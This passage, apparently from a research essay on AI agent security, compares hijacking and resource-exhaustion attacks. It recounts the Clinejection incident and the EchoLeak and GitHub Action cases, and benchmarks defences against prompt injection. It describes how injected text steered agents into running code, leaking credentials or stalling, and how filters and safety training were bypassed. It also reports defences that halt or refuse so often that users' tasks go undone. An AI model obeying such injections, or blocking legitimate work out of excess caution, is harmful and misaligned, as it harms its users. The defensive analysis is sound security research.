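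An attack on the coding assistant Cline went further. In December 2025, Cline's developers used the same GitHub Action to build an agent that sorted incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how a malicious report title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attack worked in every test on a copy of the project.

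The agent had few permissions on GitHub, and the only secret it could access directly was an Anthropic key. But its machine shared a cache with the jobs that published Cline's software each night. By replacing files in that cache, an attacker could steal the credentials for releasing new versions of a program with five million installs.

The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no reply from Cline's team and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day but revoked the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, an unknown person used the still-active token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code and did not affect its editor extensions.

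Of these three flaws, only Cline's has been linked to consequences for users, and the researcher only presumes that the intruder exploited it to hijack the agent. Failed overnight builds between 31 January and 3 February showed signs of tampering with the shared files, but not how the intruder got in. The harm was mild compared with what the token allowed, since the intruder could have released a version that stole developers' passwords.

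### Instructions planted on public web pages

Two surveys of the public web show what people are trying to make agents do. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites) and labelled each by its apparent purpose. An injection could have several labels, so the shares for each purpose add up to more than 100%.

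| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Disruptive injections outnumbered attempts at data theft by nearly 700 to one. Most of them ask for useless output, such as random numbers or one phrase repeated forever. But many of the people who write them are probably defending a website rather than attacking somebody's assistant. Site operators placed 78% of all the injections, and the main targets were programs that collect web content in bulk. The totals imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts carried both a disruptive injection and one meant to protect content. Half of the hosts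 used the same template, so a few operators or pieces of software may account for much of the total.

The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues tested them on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise pages containing 100 injections, with each page in four formats, and the models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 trials. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received plain text. The tests didn't use complete agents with tools, so they don't show how often an injection would spoil a longer task or trigger a harmful action.

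Google searched the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and published its findings in 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page led agents to a second page that sent endless text, apparently to waste their resources or make them time out. Google also found a few attempts at data theft, which it described as unsophisticated, and some instructions to delete all the files on a user's computer, which it considered unlikely to succeed.

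Google says hijacking used to offer attackers a poor return, partly because AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably even when compromised. WASP observed the same limitation in web agents and called it "security by incompetence". Google expects this protection to fade as agents improve. It reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't give the underlying numbers.

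Neither survey reliably shows how common data theft is overall. A thief who wants a company's files has more reason to email its staff, as in EchoLeak, than to post instructions on a public page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and it would miss hostile text that a website shows only to AI agents.

### Resource exhaustion in open-source agents

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on disruption of widely used software. It presents AgentDoS, a testing tool that searches an agent's source code for operations that could use up its memory or disk space. The tool then has a language model write requests that trigger those operations, and refines the requests until the agent stops responding. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

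Fifteen of the flaws have CVE numbers: seven in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI. With only three projects represented, the CVE count is a poor measure of how widespread the problem is.

The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who types requests into the agent's public web page, and the victims are the other users of the same installation. The attacker does not have to deceive the model, because the agent does what its user asks.

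One agent downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews and never deletes them. Its developers limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 MB, and limited the number of turns in each conversation, but an attacker can keep starting new conversations. On a 10 GB disk, the default in the study, 34 downloads would fill the space in about 17 minutes. A one-terabyte disk would last about 28 hours. Luo and colleagues gave each agent the minimum hardware it needed, so a well-equipped server would be harder to exhaust than their tests suggest.

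AgentDoS found the flaws cheaply, at an average of $44 per agent in model fees, or about $25 per flaw. However, it needs the agent's source code, so an attacker couldn't use it directly on a closed commercial product.

These flaws are more serious than most slowdown attacks because they affect more people. Luo and colleagues argue that an attack on the language model itself is unlikely to affect an agent's other users much, because the large companies that host models keep their customers' use separate. An agent's own server may lack this separation, so one attacker can stop it for everyone.

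### Missing attacks and missing reports

Luo and colleagues ran every test on local copies, so their results show that these agents are vulnerable but don't show that anyone has attacked them. *Clawdrain* likewise notes that studies offer little evidence from real deployments about resource attacks through third-party agent add-ons.

A shortage of reported incidents could mean that attackers seldom disrupt agents, or that owners seldom recognise and report it when they do. In simple terms:

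Reports = attacks × share recognised as attacks × share made public.

If people are ten times as likely to recognise and report a hijack as a disruption, ten reported hijacks and one reported disruption would reflect equal numbers of the two attacks.

Only a small share of disruption attacks are probably recognised. Agents loop, give up and run out of memory without any attacker, so an owner may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. Maintainers can also blame the wrong person. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills an agent's memory or disk almost to the limit and then leaves. When the next user makes a normal request, the agent fails, and that user seems to have caused the failure. A stolen credential is more likely to attract attention once somebody uses it, as happened at Cline.

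Hijacks can also go unreported, especially if the agent still completes the user's task. Some of the difference may be real, because stolen data is worth money to a thief, while a stalled agent usually isn't. An attacker could still profit by demanding payment to stop or by disrupting a competitor. Attempts at disruption are common, at least on web pages, but there is no measure of how many agents they have caused to fail.

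### A simple account of harm

The harm from hijacking depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. Let *A* be the set of those actions and *L*(*a*) the loss that action *a* would cause. The loss from one hijacked action is at most

max *L*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*.

The harm from disruption depends on what the user loses when the task isn't done. If an attack disrupts *n* agents, each doing a task worth *v*, the loss is about

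*n* × *v* × *u*.

Here *u* stands for urgency. It is zero if the user can try again later without loss and one if a delay makes the task worthless. It can be more than one if the failure also does damage, as when a robot blocks an ambulance.

The limit on hijacking is easy to underestimate. At Cline, the agent's GitHub permissions looked harmless, but running one command on a shared machine could lead to the credentials used to release software. *L*(*a*) must therefore include everything an attacker can reach from a permitted action. Hijacking can also affect many agents at once, since an attacker could have sent the EchoLeak email to any number of companies.

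Microsoft applies the same logic in its advice on the GitHub flaw, recommending that an agent never combine three capabilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. Taking away any one of them removes the worst actions from *A*.

If a hijacker can order an agent to stop, the worst hijack of that agent is at least as harmful as stopping it by disruption. Disruption can still do more harm overall if it succeeds more often, reaches more agents or lasts longer.

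#### A payment assistant

Suppose a company's assistant pays 40 supplier invoices a day and may spend up to $20,000 a day without approval. A hijacker who gets it to pay false invoices could take the full $20,000 before anyone reviews the accounts. If an attacker only stops the assistant, an employee pays the invoices by hand, which might cost $400 in wages and late fees.

Hijacking would cause the larger expected loss if it succeeded in more than 2% of attempts (400/20,000), even if disruption always succeeded. The hijacker could also let the agent pay the real invoices, so that nothing looked wrong that day.

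Disruption becomes the more harmful attack if the company restricts the assistant to suppliers whose bank details an employee has checked. A hijacker could then still cause early or duplicate payments, but the company could probably recover most of that money. Stopping the assistant would still cost the company $400.

#### A robot that stops on a road

Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots, each of which spends 10 seconds of every 10 minutes crossing a road. A separate safety system limits their speed and prevents collisions, whatever the language model outputs. A hijacker might steal a parcel worth $50 but can't drive a robot into a pedestrian. The safety system always allows a robot to stop, because its designers assumed that stopping was safe.

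An attack that stops one robot at a random moment has a 1.7% chance of leaving it on a crossing. An attack that stops all 200 at once, for example by exhausting a server they share, would leave about three on crossings on average. If the robots' positions are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one is on a crossing. The harm to a driver who swerves to avoid it could be far worse than the loss of a parcel.

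An attacker who overloads the server could do the same damage as a hijacker who orders the robots to stop, without controlling what any robot does. An attacker could also time the disruption by placing a sign or playing a false warning beside the crossing. Both examples are hypothetical. The closest evidence is from laboratory tests, where short safety warnings stopped simulated home robots and printed signs slowed the models that steer vehicles.

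### The case for ranking each threat first

The strongest argument for ranking hijacking first is that attackers can use it for both theft and sabotage. CAISI added tasks of both kinds to its tests of an assistant running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the most elaborate task, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. That hijack would also leave the user unable to work, so an attacker who can hijack an agent may not need a separate disruption attack.

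Stealing large amounts of data was among the harder tasks in CAISI's tests. But the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. The harm from leaked files can also be permanent, because nobody can recall them.

*Breaking Agents* argues that openly harmful actions have to pass other checks, which supports those who worry more about disruption. AgentDoS strengthens this argument. A request to download a file for a summary looks legitimate because it usually is, so no permission check would refuse it. Most of the agents that Luo and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

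The disclosed hijacks are a problem for this argument because the checks failed. EchoLeak got past a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links and a limit on which websites the browser could contact. The attack on the Claude Code GitHub Action got past the model's safety training and a credential scanner. In both cases, the known harm was small because researchers found the flaw and the vendor fixed it. But at Cline, where the developers ignored a researcher's report for more than five weeks, somebody published an unauthorised release.

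Limits on what an agent can reach deserve more confidence than checks that recognise harmful behaviour. For example, if a payment assistant can pay only approved suppliers, a hijacker can't make it pay anyone else unless they can change the list.

The claim that disruption is easy and general has better support, but simple fixes can stop some of these attacks. After Luo and colleagues reported that AutoGPT could fill its disk with downloads, AutoGPT's developers capped each file at 100 MB and each working folder at 1 GB, and had the program delete the folder when the task ended. Like budgets for reasoning, such caps can stop legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs hundreds of papers.

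## Whether a defence against one attack stops the other

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives a tool-using agent a user's task and hides an injection in the text that one of the tools returns. It scores hijacking by target success (how often the attacker's goal is achieved) and disruption by utility under attack (the share of user tasks still completed). Some of its injections are meant only to make the agent stop, but studies of defences usually use those that give the agent another task, so the disruption they record is a side effect of attempted hijacking.

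A defence can bring target success down to zero while utility under attack falls as well. Let *G* again be the runs τ that reach the attacker's goal and *U* those that complete the user's task. A complete defence against hijacking ensures that, for every change δ the attacker can make,

P(τ ∈ *G* | δ) = 0.

A complete defence against disruption would ensure that

P(τ ∈ *U* | δ) ≥ *b*,

where *b* is the undefended agent's success rate with no attack. A switched-off agent meets the first condition and fails the second. Defences that make an agent halt, refuse or overlook its own user's request have the same effect to a lesser degree.

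### A filter that halts the agent

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each with an injection in its input. It completes the attacker's task in 30 runs, and in 10 of those it also completes the user's task. It completes only the user's task in another 50 runs and neither task in the remaining 20. The operator then adds a filter that detects 80% of injections, whether or not the agent would have obeyed them, and halts the run whenever it detects one.

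| Outcome | No filter | Filter halts the run | Filter deletes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's task completed | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| User's task completed | 60 | 12 | 84 |
| User's task not completed | 40 | 88 | 16 |

The halting filter prevents 24 hijacks, but it also ends 48 runs in which the agent would have completed the user's task. In 40 of those runs, the agent would have ignored the injection. Target success falls by four-fifths, and the task failure rate more than doubles.

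The last column assumes the same detection rate, but the filter deletes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue. If the agent completes 90% of its tasks without an attack, it completes 72 of the 80 flagged tasks and 12 of the 20 that the filter missed. This works only if the user's task doesn't depend on the deleted text.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that, like the halting filter, replace the model's answer with a fixed rejection message. It reports no utility under attack for any of them because a rejected request has no answer to score. But a rejection leaves the user's task undone, so the results leave out this disruption. One detector, Attention Tracker, held average target success to 1% or less, but it flagged so much harmless text that the average score on the user's tasks with no attack fell from 0.74 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect.

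The same researchers tested three filters on an agent running on GPT-4o. The filters try to remove injected text and let the agent carry on. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark than AgentDojo, with more open-ended tasks.

| Filter | AgentDojo: attacker's task completed | AgentDojo: user's task completed | AgentDyn: attacker's task completed | AgentDyn: user's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 52% | 40% | 56% |
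| PISanitizer | 7% | 63% | 7% | 43% |
| DataFilter | 8% | 68% | 3% | 25% |
| PromptArmor | 6% | 38% | 1% | 6% |

All three filters prevented at least four-fifths of the hijacks on each benchmark. On AgentDojo, two of them also helped the agent finish more of its users' tasks. On AgentDyn, all three made it finish fewer, and with PromptArmor it was almost never hijacked but finished very few tasks. The filters may have deleted text that the tasks required. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tasks legitimately depend on outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a program.

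A filter that halts the agent also makes disruption easier. The attacker no longer has to manipulate the model, because any text the filter flags will end the run, and a more sensitive filter will end it more reliably. The same applies if the operator has the agent's own model check each instruction and stops the run when the model flags one. An attacker may also be able to overload a safety filter, so that the operator must either stop the agent or run it unprotected.

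### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can instead train the model to treat outside text as data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, improved an earlier method of this kind, SecAlign. Both methods put an unrelated instruction into the data that accompanies an ordinary request, then train the model to prefer an answer to the request over an answer to the injected instruction. If *x* is the input, *y*₊ the preferred answer, *y*₋ the other one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before training, the loss is

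−log σ(β[log(π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*))]).

Here σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets the scale of the comparison. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can reduce it by making the attacker's answer less likely without making the user's answer more likely.

SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the input, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the system's standing instructions, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign placed about half of the injections at the beginning. It also took its example answers from the model being trained, so that training wouldn't push it towards another model's style.

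The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacker's task completed | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo: user's task completed, under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo: user's task completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP: agent diverted (partial score) | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| WASP: attacker's goal reached (end-to-end score) | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
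| WASP: user's task completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

SecAlign is the best of the three defences on AgentDojo when judged by target success, but it stops the agent from doing almost anything. Similarly, the protective sentence used with the robot model OpenVLA stopped every backdoor hijack, but also every task the user requested.

Meta-SecAlign's utility rose by 25 points even with no attack, so most of its gain under attack has little to do with resisting attacks. Chen and colleagues found that training had removed two faults, failing to produce a usable tool call and repeatedly restarting the same calls, but they couldn't explain why. Three other models got slightly worse at AgentDojo's tasks after the same training. A fairer measure of protection against disruption is how much utility each model loses under attack. The undefended model lost 16 points and Meta-SecAlign lost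 5, so the training did prevent some disruption.

On WASP, the partial score is more informative than the end-to-end score. The percentages fit WASP's 84 tests, so the attack would have diverted the undefended agent 17 times and the defended agent once. It would have succeeded end to end only twice against the undefended agent and never against the defended one, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

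Other groups agree with Chen and colleagues about hijacking but not about utility. For the same defence on AgentDojo, Shilov and colleagues measured target success of 2% and Geng and colleagues 0%. Utility under attack was 80% in Chen and colleagues' study, 64% in Shilov and colleagues' and 19% in Geng and colleagues'. The studies may have used different versions of the model or benchmark. A developer can't rely on any one of these utility figures to predict whether the defended agent will still work.

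Training of this kind does not guarantee protection. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacking model by trial and error against Meta-SecAlign, and the attacker reached its target in 82% of new test cases. The defence also made ordinary text disruptive. In their tests of three-turn conversations with a separate request in each turn, Meta-SecAlign carried out the second request only 43% of the time when harmless outside text accompanied it, while the undefended model managed 97% to 100% throughout. Meta-SecAlign tended to go back to an earlier request or to treat the new one as data.

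Shilov and colleagues' own defence does not change the model's original parameters. It learns a factor between 0 and 1 for each of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one, and uses it to reduce the weight of untrusted text. The same attacking model reached its target in 1% of cases against this defence. On AgentDojo, target success fell from 23.1% to 0.9% and utility under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%. On AgentDyn, target success fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but utility under attack fell from 30.9% to 18.4%. The defended agent's utility on AgentDyn was almost the same without an attack (18.3%). The attacks had lowered the undefended agent's utility by about 3 points, while the defence lowered it by about 15.

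An agent that ignores an injection may also fail to report it. In a test on emails, GPT-OSS-20B told the user about injected instructions 11% of the time without the new defence and 3% of the time with it.

A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text should also resist disruption that takes the form of an instruction, such as an order to stop or to repeat the last step. But this training doesn't cover false information. Geng and colleagues tested this with planted facts that contradicted the correct answer to a user's question, so a successful hijack also made the model fail the user's task. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time, and its score on the user's questions fell from 0.91 to 0.43. With SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign method, it still gave the attacker's answer 58% of the time and scored only 0.50.

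### Separating the plan from the data

Some defences assume that an attacker can fool any model that reads hostile text, and limit what the fooled model can do. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known such design for tool-using assistants. One model plans from the user's request alone, and a second, isolated model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan needs. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL as enforcing a flow of control and data that comes only from the trusted side.

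An office assistant built this way would choose its steps before it read the calendar entry: look up the meeting, change its date and email the guests. A hostile entry could not add a step that forwards the inbox, but it could still supply a wrong date or a guest list that makes the email tool return an error. The design guarantees that the attacker can't rewrite the plan, but not that the plan will succeed. A planner that can't see what went wrong may also be worse at recovering than an ordinary agent.

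Web agents are harder to protect this way because they have to look at a page before they know what to click. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace only the parts of a page that its owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs information from a review, it sends a question to an isolated second model, which can reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can't pass a sentence such as "log in again at this address" through those replies.

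The researchers strengthened WASP's attacks on GitLab, because the originals no longer worked on recent models, and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4.

| Defence | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 97% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 8% | 100% |
| Masking | 0% | 100% |

The zero follows from the design, as long as someone has labelled the page correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the one element that held the attack, the rate rose to 6%. The last column is weak evidence about disruption, because these attacks hardly disrupted the undefended agent.

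Nikolić and colleagues leave availability attacks out of scope, which matters because most of the flaws found in their own search affected utility. In that search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an attacker who could make the second model give any permitted reply. For example, a false report that an action had failed could make the agent retry or give up. Only two flaws affected security, by letting the agent change the wrong project or add the wrong person to one. A single false "no" may be enough to disrupt the agent, whereas hijacking it requires getting an instruction through the restricted replies.

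Masking can also cause disruption when nobody is attacking. On ordinary websites whose owners haven't labelled anything, a language model has to work out from the page's structure which parts to hide. The researchers compared its choices on GitLab with labels made by hand. Of the kinds of element that either the model or the person marked as untrusted, the model missed 8.5%, which could let an attack through, and wrongly hid 19.2%, which could hinder the agent. Masking also raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%. Some tasks, such as finding a contributor's email address, required free text from a hidden element. The agent could get that text only if the user approved it first, so an unattended agent would have had to wait.

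### Limiting what the agent may do

CELLMATE (often written ceLLMate) lets a browser agent read everything but controls what it sends. Clicks are hard to regulate because the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. In early tests, Meng and colleagues barred an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, and it got there through a search engine. But any click that changes something on a website makes the browser send the site's server a request with a definite meaning, such as "add a login key to this account". CELLMATE blocks any request that its policy doesn't allow. A policy might let the agent comment on GitHub issues and do nothing else there.

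Meng and colleagues report that such policies blocked WASP's attacks and slowed the browser by 7% to 15%. The policies guarantee that a forbidden request never leaves the browser, whatever the model has read. They don't prevent harmful uses of a permitted request, so an agent allowed to comment could still post the attacker's text. The threat model covers the confidentiality and integrity of the user's data but doesn't mention availability.

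Blocking a request doesn't return the agent to its task. In the WASP run where an agent opened its user's profile settings, it then lost track of the issue it was meant to comment on. CELLMATE would have made no difference to that run if the policy allowed the agent to view the settings page. If the agent had tried to change a setting, blocking the request would have prevented the hijack, but the agent probably still wouldn't have posted the comment.

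The policy itself can be too loose, which leaves room for a hijack, or too strict, which makes the user's task impossible. Meng and colleagues had language models choose a policy for each task from a list that the website's developers supply, and the models chose correctly more than 94% of the time.

CaMeL, masking and CELLMATE therefore offer guarantees about the agent's integrity but not its availability. This is partly because a program can block actions that break a rule, but no rule can force a model to finish its work after reading misleading text.

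### The same systems under different objectives

Defences might protect against both attacks in practice, even without a guarantee. The best evidence would come from tests that change only the attacker's objective, and three studies come close to doing this.

Bazinska and colleagues built a benchmark called b³ from 194,331 attacks that players wrote in an online game. They ran the 210 strongest on 34 models. The models' ranking by resistance stayed roughly the same when the researchers strengthened the system's instructions or added a model to judge the output, but it changed across the six types of task the attacker was trying to subvert. A developer therefore can't assume that the model that best resists unauthorised tool calls, for example, also best resists denial of service.

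However, b³'s denial-of-service test is not a good measure of disruption. It covers one scenario, in which an attacker tampers with a chatbot's long-term memory to make it talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh. The score measures how much the reply is about Winnie-the-Pooh, so a chatbot that crashed or returned nothing would count as having resisted the attack. The researchers' list of denial-of-service objectives also includes endless loops, early termination and malformed output, none of which the benchmark tests.

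PIArena varies the objective more evenly, with a quarter of its attacks for each of four goals: inserting a phishing link, promoting a product, telling the user that access has run out (perhaps because of an unpaid bill), and reporting a fake technical failure. The last two are disruptive in effect, since a user who believes the message will give up. But the model has to deliver the attacker's message, so PIArena scores them as hijacks too.

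Geng and colleagues pool the four objectives in their main results and give no breakdown there, so the results don't show whether defences rank alike across them. The pooled figures do set limits. If attacks succeed at an overall rate *r*, the disruptive half must have succeeded at a rate between

max(0, 2*r* − 1) and min(1, 2*r*).

On questions about short passages, with no added defence, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, so the two disruptive objectives must have succeeded at least 40% of the time. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall rate was 31%, so the rate for the disruptive objectives could be anywhere from 0% to 62%.

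The same test shows that a model can resist hijacking better than most and still be disrupted more. Of the ten models tested, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-lowest target success, at 61%, but the lowest score on the user's questions under attack, at 0.51. GPT-5 delivered the attacker's message more often but still scored 0.81, so many of its replies both delivered that message and answered the user's question. All ten models scored at least 0.99 without an attack, so differences in basic ability don't explain why GPT-OSS-120B scored lower under attack.

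In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested 14 classes of attack on eight agent designs, including AutoGPT and LangGraph, all running on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. They counted a run as broken if the agent overstepped its permissions or budget, acted on the wrong person's authority, adopted a changed goal, or gave a wrong answer. A wrong answer counted only if it could be traced to the attack in the log.

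| Class of attack | Runs broken, average over designs |
|---|---|
| Running up costs ("denial of wallet") | 62% |
| Confusing whose authority applies | 54% |
| Poisoned search or document results | 47% |
| Manipulating the plan | 44% |
| Direct or indirect prompt injection | under 20% |

Denial of wallet, which runs up an agent's costs, was the most successful attack. But exceeding a budget and adopting a new goal are different measures of success, so we can't conclude from the table that disruption was easier than hijacking. The study also gives no average success rate for "objective hijacking", only an exposure label for each design. One design, Open-Researcher, has the highest label for both objective hijacking and denial of wallet. OpenDevin has it only for objective hijacking, and AutoGPT and CrewAI have it only for denial of wallet.

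That would suggest designs rank differently on the two attacks, but the labels are hard to trust. All eight designs have the highest label for direct prompt injection. That label is supposed to mean an attack broke at least 30% of runs, but direct prompt injection's average success rate is under 20%.

### Whether limits on effort stop a hijack

Step caps and budgets are the usual protection against disruption that wastes resources. They do little against a short hijack. Suppose the agent reads an injection at step *s* and needs *k* more steps to do what it asks. The hijack finishes under a cap of *N* steps whenever

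*s* + *k* ≤ *N*.

If an agent is capped at 20 steps and reads the injection at step 3, the hijacker has 17 steps left. Blocking a two-step hijack at that point would require a cap of four, which would also stop a user's task that normally takes six steps. A cap could still interrupt a long hijack, such as one that involves filling in several forms. Monitors that look for unusually heavy reasoning, like the one tested against slowed shopping agents, would miss a hijack that only sends one quick email.

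Puppala and colleagues provide some evidence for this difference. When they relaxed one restriction at a time, such as the number of retries or the range of tools, the rate for denial of wallet rose from 58% to 81% (they give the standard rate as both 58% and 62%). The rates for poisoned results and plan manipulation changed by less than 10 points. On two designs, removing retries substantially reduced denial of wallet, while stopping the agent from writing to its long-term memory reduced the other two by up to 35%. They conclude that tighter settings can fix denial of wallet but not the other two, which depend on what the agent believes and how it plans.

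Retries can make hijacking more likely. Take the invented agent whose 100 attacked runs included 30 hijacks and 25 runs in which it did neither task. If the operator's software automatically tries again whenever the user's task fails, up to three attempts in all, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hijack rises from 30% to 39%:

0.30 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.39.

Each retry may finish the task, but it also gives the attacker another chance to hijack the agent. The operator could reduce that risk by leaving out the page or email that the agent read just before it failed, if the task can be done without it.

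A limit on money works differently from a limit on steps. Meng and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets an agent check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. A hijacker could still make the agent buy the wrong thing in a single step, but each order would cost the user less than $50. The policy would also need a daily limit, or the hijacker could make the agent order again.
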